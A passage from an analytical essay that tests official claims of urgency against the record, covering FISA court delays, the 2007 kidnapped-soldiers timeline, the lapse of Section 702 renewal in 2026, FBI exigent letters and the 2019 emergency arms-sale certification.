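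This is the strongest evidence in the officials' favor. Both orders required probable cause, so a change in the legal standard does not explain the drop. The main difference was that the court now had to make the finding for each selector, which took more work and may have kept out some weak cases that the NSA would have approved. The NSA did lose coverage, and later that year Congress passed a law that removed most of the burden for targets abroad.

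But the evidence concerns foreigners overseas, and it does not show that their communications were urgent. It supports hiring more legal staff or adopting a different rule for foreign targets.

### A standard that some collection could not meet

Part of the program could not have met the requirements for an ordinary FISA order, however quickly the court worked. To collect telephone and internet metadata in bulk, the NSA had to take the records of enormous numbers of people who were not suspected of anything, and no lawyer could have shown probable cause for each of them.

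The NSA had met a related obstacle before the attacks. In 1999, while preparing for possible terrorism around the millennium, it proposed to trace contacts through American telephone numbers while hiding the numbers from its own analysts. The Office of Intelligence Policy and Review replied that December that this was electronic surveillance under FISA and was not permitted for numbers the court had not approved. NSA staff revived the proposal after September 11. The Justice Department later accepted the NSA's view of the law, but in 2001 the obstacle was a legal interpretation almost two years old, not the court's speed.

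To bring bulk collection under FISA, the government relied on two provisions of the act with a lower standard. It used the provision on devices that record the addressing information of communications for internet metadata, and the provision on business records for telephone records. Both required the information to be relevant to an authorized investigation. The government argued that a whole archive could be relevant because analysts needed it to find unknown terrorists through their contacts, and the judges accepted this argument in 2004 and 2006.

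Speed is a respectable argument for keeping a bulk archive of telephone records. When a new number turns up, an analyst can search records the agency already has instead of waiting for a telephone company to produce them. In August 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would look at only one in every four million telephone records it had stored. On this view, the agency had to keep the rest so that analysts could find that one quickly.

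But the decision to build the archive was not urgent in the same way, because it could be made once, in advance, and a court could review it. When the court did review it, the NSA lost little. Officials regarded the 2004 order as a great success and generally agreed that it gave them all the authority they had sought. The 2006 order did not require analysts to change how they used the telephone records, and NSA staff could still approve searches without asking a judge each time.

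The court also later wrote an exception for emergencies into one of its orders. In January 2009 it learned that the NSA had been checking incoming telephone records every day against a list of numbers, most of which nobody had properly vetted. That March the court ordered the government to seek its approval for each search, but it allowed immediate searches when there was an imminent threat to life, provided the government told the court by the end of the next business day.

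The evidence about the standard for surveillance of the content of calls and emails is more mixed. In 2002 Senator Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to lower the standard from probable cause to "reasonable suspicion" for people who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. A judge would still have had to approve each application, but the government could have acted on weaker evidence.

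The administration declined to support lowering the standard from probable cause. Baker told the Senate committee that the Justice Department was still studying whether the lower standard was constitutional, and that a mistake could endanger investigations and prosecutions. He also doubted that the change was needed. He said probable cause might not have "caused any difficulties" in getting the warrants the government required, in which case the change offered little to gain and perhaps much to lose.

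These remarks drew attention in 2006, after Hayden had acknowledged that the program allowed surveillance on weaker grounds than FISA required. The lawyer and blogger Glenn Greenwald (2006) argued that the remarks directly contradicted the administration's explanation, which he called "clearly false". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out that Baker's statement existed in two versions. The version published by the Senate committee lacked key paragraphs about DeWine's bill, and nobody had established why.

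Greenwald's criticism is fair but somewhat too strong. Baker said that the department would need a significant review to find out whether the standard caused problems, and that it had to consult other agencies. He did not say that the standard caused none. The bill also would not have helped with American targets, or with the time and labor that each application took. Still, the testimony shows that, nine months into the program, the administration passed up an offer to lower the standard and told Congress that the change might be unnecessary.

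### Reluctance to ask

Hayden's public reason for not seeking a new law was that a debate would expose the NSA's methods. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found anecdotal evidence that officials already had this fear when early efforts to amend FISA stopped. The fear was plausible in October 2001, but the administration was willing to discuss FISA in public when doing so served its interests. At the same 2002 hearing, Baker supported another bill, which would let the government watch a foreign terrorist who belonged to no group.

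Fear of publicity also does not explain why officials did not apply to the court. The court works in secret, and its presiding judge was briefed on the program in January 2002. The government obtained the first order for part of the program more than two years later.

In September 2002 the NSA tried to obtain FISA authority for some collection and failed, for reasons that redactions largely conceal. Talks about court orders for content took place in June 2005, six months before the New York Times exposed the program. Both events count against the idea that everyone involved was determined to avoid judges.

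Pressure from elsewhere nevertheless explains much of the timing. The first transition followed the Justice Department's revolt in March 2004. Bush told Comey then that he needed only until May 6, when the current authorization would expire, and that he would shut the program down if Congress had not fixed FISA by that date. Justice Department lawyers completed a new legal justification that day, and the program continued without an amendment to FISA. According to the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, outside events were the main reason for the decision to seek an order for telephone records in May 2006. The government applied twelve days after USA Today reported that the database existed.

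The length of the program is harder to defend than its beginning. In October 2001 the NSA's general counsel concluded that the program was lawful, partly because FISA lacked speed and agility and partly because the authorization was temporary, lasting 30 days. The second reason grew weaker with each renewal. NSA lawyers said they did not write a formal legal opinion partly because they lacked time and partly because they considered one unnecessary after the Attorney General had certified the program. The pace of operations could explain the lack of an opinion in the first weeks, but it is a poor explanation for why there was still none years later.

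For a time, the program even covered a target that suited FISA well. From around the 2003 invasion of Iraq until March 2004, the NSA used the program, with Bush's permission, against the Iraqi Intelligence Service. The CIA's director had determined that the service was engaged in terrorism and threatened the United States. But an enemy government's spy agency is a typical foreign power, the kind of known target Hayden himself said FISA was built for.

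The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that several considerations favored starting the move to FISA before March 2004, especially as the program came to seem more like a permanent tool than a temporary response. He cited its substantial effect on Americans' privacy, the unstable legal reasoning behind it, and the secrecy that sharply restricted how FBI agents and analysts could use the information. Those restrictions matter for the argument about speed because collecting a lead quickly helps only if the people who must act on it can use it.

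### Did the extra speed produce results?

If speed was essential, one might expect the program's successes to show it. The inspectors could not establish this either way.

The FBI made one of the few attempts to measure the program's results. Its analysts sampled leads that the NSA had sent between about October 2001 and December 2005, and found that 1.2 percent had helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. FBI leaders nonetheless called the program valuable, and Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, said he would not dismiss a program because of its percentage of hits. That is reasonable, since one lead that stops an attack could justify hundreds that go nowhere.

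The CIA did not track how it used the program's reports, and its inspector general could not determine how useful they were overall. Officials across the agencies tended to cite the same few successes. The Justice Department's inspector general judged that the program had helped some investigations but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

Senior CIA officials praised the program as more timely and flexible than getting a FISA warrant, but working-level CIA officers often found its reports vague and relied on other sources that were more timely and easier to reach. Too few of these officers had clearance to use the program, and those with clearance received little training. FBI agents complained that the reports contained too little detail and that the program did not rank threats adequately.

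Hayden told the inspectors in 2009 that the program's value lay in knowing that the NSA was covering communications between terrorists abroad and people in the United States. This gave officials confidence that there were no more terrorist cells in the country. That is a serious benefit, but it comes from broad, continuous coverage and depends much less on starting each wiretap within minutes.

More importantly, none of these assessments compared the program with its lawful alternative. Showing that speed required bypassing the court would mean identifying the useful leads and working out which of them the NSA would have lost by waiting a day and a half for an emergency authorization. The inspectors' published findings do not include a count of such losses. This does not prove that the number was zero, but the people who claimed urgency were in a position to keep the records.

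### A verdict on each complaint

Officials were right that an ordinary order took too long for targets who changed phones every few weeks, and that even emergency authorization could miss a single call or a phone that would be gone within hours. But this did not justify bypassing the court altogether, because many leads would have lasted longer than a day and a half, and the judge did not cause the delay in emergency authorization.

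The complaint about the labor of getting court orders was justified for foreigners abroad, as the fall in coverage in 2007 shows, and it supported changing the law for those targets. It did much less to justify surveillance without a court order of people inside the United States.

The legal standard was a real obstacle to bulk collection under an ordinary warrant. The government needed a different legal basis, which it eventually found and could have sought much earlier. The argument that probable cause impeded surveillance of individual targets was weak, given what the administration told Congress in 2002.

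Of the four explanations, reluctance to face an outside decision is the hardest to prove, and the evidence does not show that officials invented the urgency in October 2001. But reluctance fits the later years better than lack of time does, because the executive branch waited years to ask for an order that took the court weeks to approve.

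## What happened when Congress was asked to remove the delay?

In the summer of 2007 the Bush administration took its argument about speed to Congress. Judge Vinson had ruled that the surveillance court must find probable cause for each foreign selector, and officials wanted Congress to lift that requirement for foreigners abroad. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, presented much of the administration's case, citing the work that one FISA request took and the delay in wiretapping insurgents who had kidnapped American soldiers.

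### Two hundred hours for one telephone number

McConnell told the El Paso Times in August 2007 that it took "about 200 man hours to do one telephone number", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fascinating Interview with DNI McConnell about New FISA Legislation*. He said Urdu, Farsi and Arabic speakers had to stop their normal work to explain what they knew about a target and why. Someone then had to write up the case, collect signatures and take it through the Justice Department to the court. Congress had already changed the law temporarily by then, and the administration wanted to make the change permanent.

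Critics multiplied the figure by the number of applications. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, repeated Wired's calculation that 2,181 applications in 2006 would have taken 436,200 hours. Schneier on Security's *Interview with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell* cited a similar calculation, which implied that 218 cleared employees did nothing but write FISA warrants, and called this unlikely.

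The 200-hour estimate is less absurd than the critics suggested. Analysts, linguists, FBI agents and lawyers at several agencies shared the work, and a total of 218 full-time jobs among them is high but possible. The estimate also measures labor rather than elapsed time, so 200 hours would take one person five weeks but a team of twenty only ten hours.

McConnell said the government had warrants for "100 or less" targets inside the United States, which he called manageable, and that foreign targets numbered "in the thousands", according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). At his rate, 2,000 foreign numbers would keep about 200 people busy for a year. If the estimate was even roughly right, it was a good reason to hire more staff or to stop requiring individual applications for foreigners abroad. It was not a reason to change the rule for people in the United States, since he had called the number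 of warrants there manageable.

### The kidnapped soldiers

On May 12, 2007, insurgents attacked an American position south of Baghdad and captured three soldiers. The administration made the delay in monitoring the suspected kidnappers a central part of its argument to Congress that July, according to AP (2007). McConnell's office released a timeline on September 27, more than seven weeks after the new law took effect.

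The House Intelligence Committee's *The case of the 10th Mountain Soldiers and FISA*, a memo by the Democratic majority's staff, reproduces the timeline with hostile commentary. Intelligence agencies put all available resources into the search as soon as they learned of the attack. On May 14 they asked the surveillance court to amend an existing order relevant to the case, and the court did so that day. On May 15 they wanted further communications that they could collect only under FISA, and they used the emergency route.

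| May 15, 2007 | What officials did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:52 a.m. | Agencies discussed their options, and the NSA told the Justice Department what it wanted to collect | 52 min |
| 10:52 a.m.–12:53 p.m. | Officials found that existing orders covered part of it, and the NSA's general counsel agreed that the rest met the emergency requirements | 2 h 1 min |
| 12:53–5:15 p.m. | Administration lawyers and intelligence officials discussed legal and operational issues | 4 h 22 min |
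| 5:15–7:18 p.m. | The Justice Department's FISA office received the formal request, looked for someone who could approve it, and got approval from Attorney General Gonzales | 2 h 3 min |
| 7:18–7:38 p.m. | The FBI notified the other agencies, and surveillance began | 20 min |

Officials spent none of these nine hours and 38 minutes waiting for a judge. The parts of the delay most clearly due to FISA were the two hours before 12:53, when officials were establishing that the request met the statute's requirements, and the time needed to brief Gonzales.

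It does not explain why Gonzales was so hard to reach. He was at a conference in Texas, and Solicitor General Paul Clement, who was acting in his place, had left for the day. The Deputy Attorney General had resigned the day before, according to the committee's staff. Congress had also authorized the Assistant Attorney General for national security to approve emergency surveillance, but the Justice Department did not change its rules to let him do so until June 12.

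It is harder to say who was responsible for the longest delay, the four hours and 22 minutes of discussion. The committee's staff argued that surveillance could have started at 12:53, because the NSA's lawyer had found the requirements met and the Attorney General could approve a request orally within minutes. Dean Boyd, a Justice Department spokesman, told AP that the NSA's view was not enough, and that his department needed more information and had "novel legal questions" to resolve. He was right that the law left the decision to the Attorney General. But FISA did not dictate how long the executive branch spent deliberating over those questions.

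McConnell's office, however, told Congress that the government had to spend "valuable time" on an emergency authorization to comply with the law, according to Reuters' *US details wiretap delays in Iraq kidnap case* (2007). McConnell made the same case on September 20, 2007, in the hearing published as the House Intelligence Committee's *FISA Hearing* (2008). He said FISA applied only because the insurgents' communications crossed a wire in the United States, and that the NSA could have listened at once if they had used push-to-talk phones. He conceded that officials could have moved faster, but he objected to having to show probable cause for a foreigner abroad. Boyd raised a similar objection, asking why the government had to do this at all, "regardless of whether it takes an hour, two hours, three hours or 12 hours".

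Each side's reading is defensible. Almost none of the delay would have occurred if FISA had not applied, which supports exempting foreigners abroad. But with FISA in force and an authorized official at hand, the process might have taken three or four hours, which supports keeping such an official on duty. Boyd's question shows that he objected to the requirement itself, however quickly officials could meet it.

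Some of the public claims were wrong. At the hearing, Representative Heather Wilson, a New Mexico Republican, asked whether the government had been unable to listen for 12 hours "immediately following their attack", and McConnell said that was correct. The delay came three days after the attack, lasted less than ten hours and affected only part of the collection. In 2008, the Congressional Record shows, a House member was still saying that the government had needed to "get lawyered up" and apply to the court for a warrant. But the surveillance on May 15 began under the Attorney General's authority, before the government applied to a judge.

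One soldier was later found dead, and the other two were still missing that September. The timeline does not show whether an earlier start would have helped find them.

### What the new laws changed

The Protect America Act of August 2007 excluded surveillance directed at people reasonably believed to be outside the United States from FISA's definition of electronic surveillance, even if the NSA intercepted their communications on American soil. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could order companies to cooperate. The surveillance court reviewed the NSA's procedures for deciding who was abroad, but only after collection had begun, and it could reject them only if they were "clearly erroneous". Targeting someone inside the country still required a court order.

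The act removed the delay for foreign targets and most of the labor, but it also widened the government's power. Kenneth Wainstein, the Assistant Attorney General for national security, told the House Intelligence Committee that outside FISA the government did not have to connect a foreign target to any foreign power. The NSA could therefore target foreigners who were not suspected terrorists or agents, and collect their calls with Americans, as long as it was seeking foreign intelligence.

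Wainstein saw this as a return to what Congress had intended in 1978, when most international calls traveled by radio and fell largely outside FISA. James Baker, the former head of the Justice Department's FISA office, disagreed. According to Representative John Tierney, Baker testified that Congress had anticipated fiber-optic cables, and that the real issues were who should authorize surveillance and on what justification, neither of which is a question of speed.

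Democrats had offered a narrower bill, H.R. 3356. Silvestre Reyes, the committee's chairman, said it allowed surveillance of foreign targets as a group, without individual findings of probable cause, and let the government compel companies to help. McConnell opposed it because he thought its definitions might still leave the court involved, and he said his team of 20 lawyers had too little time to study seven drafts before Congress's August recess. His concern about time was reasonable for a complicated statute, but it was also a reason to take more time over the administration's bill, which Congress passed on the same timetable.

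The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced the temporary law and created Section 702. Under that section, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies will collect for up to a year. The court must normally approve the rules for choosing targets and protecting Americans' privacy before collection begins, but if there is no time, officials may start at once and submit the paperwork within seven days.

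McConnell had told Tierney in 2007 that he would object to advance review of the NSA's methods because its targets changed all the time. But a court can approve general rules in advance without approving each target, and Section 702 has worked this way since 2008.

The 2008 act also gave the government seven days instead of 72 hours to apply to the court after an ordinary emergency authorization. This eased the burden on lawyers preparing applications, but it would not have shortened the delay on May 15, 2007, all of which came before or just after the Attorney General's approval. The change also lets surveillance run up to four days longer before the government must apply to a judge.

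Other parts of the act had little to do with delay. The act required a court order to target an American abroad, which had previously needed only the Attorney General's approval. It also gave legal immunity to companies that had helped with the President's Surveillance Program. McConnell had argued that the agencies needed such companies' cooperation, which may be true, but protecting them from lawsuits over past help did not make approvals faster.

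### A warrant to search data already collected

The proposal would require a warrant only when an agent searches stored Section 702 data for an American's communications. It would not change the collection itself.

The government objects to the number of searches as well as the delay, although that number had fallen sharply by 2024. The FBI counted 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the news site anoni.net. That was about a third more than in 2024, but only about 20 a day.

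Even so, if each search required the 200 hours that McConnell estimated for a FISA request, 7,413 searches would occupy more than 700 people full-time for a year. The objection therefore has some force against requiring a full application for every search.

Reformers answered with a narrower rule, which Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed in 2024. Agents could run a search immediately and see whether it found anything, but they would need a court order to read an American's messages. Supporters cited a government figure that FBI agents read the content after only 1.58 percent of searches. At that share, the searches of 2025 would have led to about 117 applications, or roughly 23,000 hours of work at McConnell's rate, which a dozen people could do in a year.

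The Senate rejected Durbin's proposal, and a similar House amendment failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Both had exceptions for emergencies and consent. Those exceptions would not help an agent who learns of an emergency only by reading the message, the case that worries former NSA lawyer Stewart Baker. The initial search would at least tell the agent that an American had been in contact with a foreign target.

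The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, had split over the same issue in 2023. Three of its five members recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval before agents could read the results of searches for Americans, with exceptions for consent and exigent circumstances (emergencies that leave no time to get a warrant). Their proposal did not require probable cause for intelligence searches, so it also answered part of the complaint that early leads could never meet that standard. The two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, thought that requiring court approval would cripple the part of the program most useful for preventing attacks inside the country.

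Judges have also disagreed. The surveillance court has repeatedly approved the program without requiring warrants for these searches. But in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a terrorism case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that searching stored Section 702 data could raise a separate question under the Fourth Amendment. In a decision unsealed in January 2025, the trial judge found that the FBI's searches for the defendant's communications had required a warrant. Her ruling, which does not bind other courts, still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

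### The authority lapses

Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes. The House rejected a five-year deal, and 20 Republicans then helped block the 18-month version, according to Kim (2026) in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*.

On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, again without a warrant requirement. According to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), the bill would instead require FBI agents to get a lawyer's approval before a search and to send a written justification to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and misuse could bring up to five years in prison. Nobody outside the executive branch could refuse a search. Like a warrant requirement, these steps would take time, though an FBI lawyer could probably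 answer faster than a court.

The Senate passed a 45-day extension instead, and in June it voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On June 11 another short extension failed in the House by 198 to 218, and the authority lapsed the next day. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said the 19 Republicans who voted no wanted a warrant requirement, according to DeCamp (2026), in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*. Democrats objected instead to Bill Pulte, then the acting Director of National Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The vote was therefore not a clear victory for the warrant proposal.

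Collection continued anyway, because the surveillance court had approved another year of it on March 17. In April, national security officials had scrambled to prepare for possible blind spots, as Kim noted. In November, Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone. He still wanted a prompt renewal because companies might stop complying, which is a real risk but a different one from an immediate loss of intelligence.

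The court's March ruling also casts doubt on the official search counts. The government has not published the ruling, but the New York Times reported that the court objected to filters that let analysts narrow results to one American's messages, and that the judge considered this a search of that person. IBTimes UK reported that analysts had used the filters without the approvals and records the law requires. If the government did not log those searches, the true number for 2025 is higher than 7,413, and the estimate of 117 court applications is too low. The Justice Department reportedly appealed.

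In November, Clayton, the Attorney General and the CIA's director warned Congress that delaying renewal would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Trump had said he opposed renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill, a condition that is hard to reconcile with that warning. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before the new Congress met because it would pass "a very different 702". Collection could continue until March 17, 2027, so his concern was at least partly about the law's terms. As of November 18, congressional negotiators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, and Congress had not adopted a warrant requirement.

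## What did investigators find in other urgent bypasses?

Redactions hide many of the figures needed to judge whether the President's Surveillance Program had to bypass the court. The record is fuller for two other claims of urgency. FBI staff told telephone companies that emergencies required them to hand over customers' records at once. In 2019 the Secretary of State certified an emergency so that arms sales to the Middle East could proceed without the usual review by Congress. An inspector general examined each case, and the two reports include dates and documents that readers can use to compare the claim with what officials did.

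### The lawful routes to telephone records

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally forbids telephone companies from giving the government records about their customers. The FBI wanted call records, which do not include the content of calls. It could get these records with a grand jury subpoena in a criminal investigation. In a terrorism or espionage investigation, a senior FBI official could sign a national security letter, a written demand certifying that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation.

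No judge had to approve a national security letter. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), an agent's request normally still needed the agreement of a supervisor and the field office's deputy head and lawyer before the head of the office signed it.

The act also let a company volunteer records in an emergency if it reasonably believed that an immediate danger of death or serious injury justified doing so. In March 2006 Congress loosened this requirement to a good-faith belief and dropped the word "immediate". FBI lawyers later advised that the company could rely on the FBI's word alone and that an agent could make the request orally. The FBI did not have to apply to anyone afterwards, although it did have to after emergency surveillance under FISA. So when a life was in danger,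 getting records lawfully could be about as fast as making a telephone call.

### From New York to headquarters

Soon after the September 11 attacks, the FBI's New York office arranged for a telephone company's fraud analyst to work on its premises and look up the hijackers' calls. At first, agents gave him a subpoena before he gave them any records. They could get subpoenas quickly because several federal prosecutors worked in the same offices.

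The prosecutors eventually left. In November 2002 the analyst began accepting an "exigent letter" instead, for reasons that are partly redacted. The letter cited exigent circumstances and stated that the FBI had already submitted requests for subpoenas to the US Attorney's Office. The agent who signed the first one described the letters as "placeholders", and the New York office later served the subpoenas. The office was in effect using an emergency authorization that Congress had never enacted. If the prosecutors' departure had delayed the subpoenas, the FBI could have asked for a prosecutor to return.

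Agents from New York then helped set up the Communications Analysis Unit at FBI headquarters, which analyzed telephone records for the rest of the bureau. Three telephone companies placed employees in the unit's office, with access to their companies' databases. The unit supported investigations, but its staff had no authority to open one or to sign a national security letter. The staff adopted the New York letter almost word for word. Between March 2003 and November 2006, they issued at least 722 such letters, covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers, according to the *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010).

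The unit issued 70 of these letters in 2003, 323 in 2004, 294 in 2005 and 35 in 2006. The practice peaked in 2004, more than two years after the attacks that prompted it.

### Real emergencies and ordinary cases

The unit used some of the letters for urgent matters, such as bomb threats, a plot to set off explosives, and kidnappings, including that of an American in Iraq. But it also used them to hunt fugitives and investigate leaks to the press. In one operation, staff used exigent letters and other informal requests to get records for hundreds of phone numbers associated with a terrorist who was already dead. The supervisors responsible told investigators that the circumstances were not exigent.

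Fine reported that the unit issued many of the letters when there was no emergency, but he gave no count. A reliable count was probably impossible because the staff did not write down why they needed the records.

All but 17 of the 722 letters also stated that the FBI had already submitted requests for subpoenas, but in most cases it had not. An FBI lawyer told the bureau's general counsel in July 2006 that national security letters were following within two or three days. For three large operations in 2005 and 2006, however, the paperwork mostly arrived 20 days to six months after the records.

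The emergency exception existed for bomb threats, when waiting two or three days would have been too long. That delay would rarely have mattered in a leak investigation or an inquiry into a dead man's contacts.

The unit also got records through requests less formal than a letter. Staff asked the company employees by e-mail, by telephone, in person and on sticky notes, and obtained records or searches for more than 3,500 numbers this way. A senior FBI counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Staff also asked for "sneak peeks", in which an employee looked up a number and described the records or let staff view the screen. One company's employee estimated that he had done this about 300 times.

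This informality made the searches broader as well as faster. Only 77 of the 722 letters specified a date range, so the FBI often received records covering much longer periods than a national security letter would have produced.

In December 2004, during a leak investigation, a supervisor in the unit signed an exigent letter for the telephone records of reporters at the Washington Post and the New York Times. The agent on the case had asked only whether the reporters' calls could be traced. He had not requested the records or told anyone that the matter was urgent. The Attorney General had not given the approval that federal rules required for the request. Only three of the calls fell within the period the agent considered relevant. The records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years, until the inspector general's staff found them.

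Fine's office also checked 37 surveillance court applications that involved numbers from the unit's informal requests, and found five misstatements in sworn declarations. FBI staff had told the court that information came from national security letters when it had come from an exigent letter, a conversation or some other source. The Justice Department considered the errors immaterial but reported them to the court.

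### How the exception became routine

A telephone company analyst, not an FBI lawyer, brought the letter to headquarters, according to Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief. Rogers said he learned of it in May 2003, while his staff were working on a bomb threat. The analyst told him that lawyers had approved it for emergencies in New York, and Rogers signed without asking which lawyers.

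He knew about the lawful emergency exception and had used it in other situations, but he regarded exigent letters as different. When investigators asked whether "exigent" meant a threat of death or serious injury, he said it meant "rapidly moving events" that needed immediate attention. An FBI counterterrorism unit can describe most of its work that way, so under this definition the letter, which had begun as a response to an emergency, could be used for nearly anything someone wanted quickly.

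Newcomers then learned the practice from colleagues, who treated it as settled. Investigators interviewed 29 people from the unit, and 27 had little or no experience with national security letters. The unit's supervisory agents said they received no training on these letters until 2007. One supervisor signed 139 exigent letters, often after he had received the records. The company employees sometimes wrote the letters themselves, and one kept a shortcut on his computer desktop to produce them. He and his colleagues usually did not know why the FBI wanted the records, and one of them said it wasn't his place to police the FBI.

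Several people had a chance to stop the letters. Three supervisors said they raised concerns with Rogers and he told them to continue. Rogers did not recall this. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but allowed them to continue, and in 2006 they revised the wording and approved further use.

A backlog of missing subpoenas and national security letters built up. Between May and October 2006, FBI officials signed 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records the bureau already had, sometimes for more than three years. None of the 11 disclosed that the FBI already had the records. The law did not allow the FBI to approve a request retroactively, and some of the phone numbers had nothing to do with national security. Unlike emergency authorizations under FISA, the exigent letters set no deadline for the promised paperwork, and the FBI kept the records whether or not it came.

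One company began its own check on October 10, 2006. Its employee stamped each exigent letter with a statement that an emergency involved danger of death or serious injury, and refused to hand over records until the FBI requester had initialed the statement. The employee received only 13 more letters, the last on November 6. The timing suggests that the stamp may have stopped the letters, but another possible reason is that the inspector general's staff had begun asking about them that year, during a congressionally ordered review of national security letters.

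The FBI banned the practice in March 2007, when the first results of that review came out. It trained its staff, issued guidance on the emergency exception and moved the telephone company employees out of its offices. It also purged the records for nearly a fifth of the telephone numbers involved. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, FBI officials said the companies could still answer quickly in an emergency. The speed had come mainly from the companies' ready access to their databases, and the FBI kept most of it after restoring the legal requirements.

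### The arms sales of May 2019

Congress has a different kind of check on arms sales. It does not strictly have to authorize them in advance, because a sale can go ahead if Congress does nothing. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the government must formally notify Congress of large sales and, for most countries, then wait 30 days. For sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the Arms Control Association puts the threshold at $14 million for major equipment and $50 million for other items. Congress can block a sale during the waiting period by passing a joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution.

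By custom, the State Department also sends key committees an informal notice before the formal one. If a member places a "hold" on a sale, the department generally does not send the formal notice. A hold has no legal force, but it can last indefinitely.

The act allows the President to waive the waiting period by certifying, with a detailed justification, that an emergency requires the sale to go ahead immediately. He doesn't have to seek approval later. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used this power on May 23, 2019, for 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of them, six for more than a year. They objected mainly to civilian deaths in Saudi-led airstrikes in Yemen.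 Some also cited the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents.

The inspector general's office reconstructed the sequence, although the department blacked out several steps in the public version.

| 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | Sixteen sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are stuck behind holds |
| April | Department staff first cite Iranian threats as grounds for a proposed emergency certification |
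| May 4 | Pompeo gives his staff an instruction (redacted) |
| May 21 | Pompeo briefs Congress on Iranian threats |
| May 23–24 | Pompeo signs the certification, and the department sends it to Congress |
| July 24–29 | Trump vetoes three measures to block the sales, and the Senate fails to override him |

The waiting period was 30 days, so if the department had formally notified Congress by April 24, the wait would have ended by the day it sent the emergency certification. Holds could not legally have prevented this, though the department would have had to break with the custom of respecting them. Trump would probably have vetoed any resolution of disapproval then too. The department would also have needed to foresee the danger, but staff were already discussing Iranian threats as grounds for an emergency in April. Officials could therefore have saved at least some of the same time by starting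 the ordinary procedure earlier.

The threat was serious. The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, were firing missiles and drones at Saudi and Emirati territory, and officials said that threats from Iran increased around the time Pompeo signed. But the State Department Office of Inspector General noted that Congress had already let sales of air and missile defense systems go ahead. The 22 transfers included a Patriot air defense missile for the Emirates, but also engine maintenance, training for a presidential guard and a "transformation project" for the Saudi defense ministry. At least $3.8 billion of the sales on hold were for precision-guided munitions and related items, the category that most concerned the members of Congress who had placed the holds.

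### What slow delivery proves

The review took place between October and December 2019, five to seven months after the certification. By then only four of the 22 transfers had been completed, according to redacted passages that the Press Herald reported. Eleven more were due to start arriving before the end of the year, and five would not start until 2020 or later. Precision-guided munitions were among the first items to arrive.

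These figures became the main evidence for doubting the emergency. JURIST's *US State Department did not evaluate civilian risk in Saudi Arabia arms* (2020) cited the four completed transfers and the timeline as reasons to doubt Pompeo's claim. Eliot Engel, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that the emergency was a sham, according to Common Dreams (2020).

Slow delivery is useful evidence against a claim of urgency, but it is weaker than it looks. Weapons often take months or years to make, and signing earlier can bring forward even a distant delivery. If a missile takes 18 months to build, skipping a 30-day wait gets it to the buyer a month sooner. But the same is true of almost every arms sale, in war or peace, so to justify an emergency, officials would need to explain why that particular month mattered.

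A fairer test is how quickly officials took the steps they controlled, and here the record is mixed. The State Department had approved all 14 commercial sales by June 2019, which is consistent with urgency. The other eight transfers were sales by the US government, for which the Defense Department has to send the buyer a formal offer. As of November, about six months after the certification, it had sent only six of the eight offers. Foreign governments had signed only three of those six and rejected one. It is hard to argue that those sales could not have waited 30 days in May.

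R. Clarke Cooper, the assistant secretary responsible for arms transfers, replied that the delivery figures were out of date. He said the most critical commercial deliveries had come almost immediately, and he called the certification itself "perhaps the most major 'deliverable'" because it showed American resolve to allies and enemies.

Cooper's argument is worth taking seriously, because a public signal can be urgent even when the hardware is not. But the statute concerns a different kind of urgency, an emergency that requires an immediate sale. If the main purpose was to send a message, a smaller package of weapons that could arrive quickly might have been enough, without services that would run until 2025.

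### Emergencies since 2019

Presidents had used this power three times before 2019: for North Yemen in 1979, and for Saudi Arabia in 1984 and in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. President Biden later used it twice to sell weapons to Israel during the war in Gaza, according to Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress*. In his second term, Trump has used it more often.

| Announced | Recipients | Reported value |
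|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2025 | Israel | About $4 billion |
| Early March 2026 | Israel | $660 million |
| Later in March 2026 | United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Jordan | More than $23 billion |
| May 1, 2026 | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait, United Arab Emirates | More than $8.6 billion |

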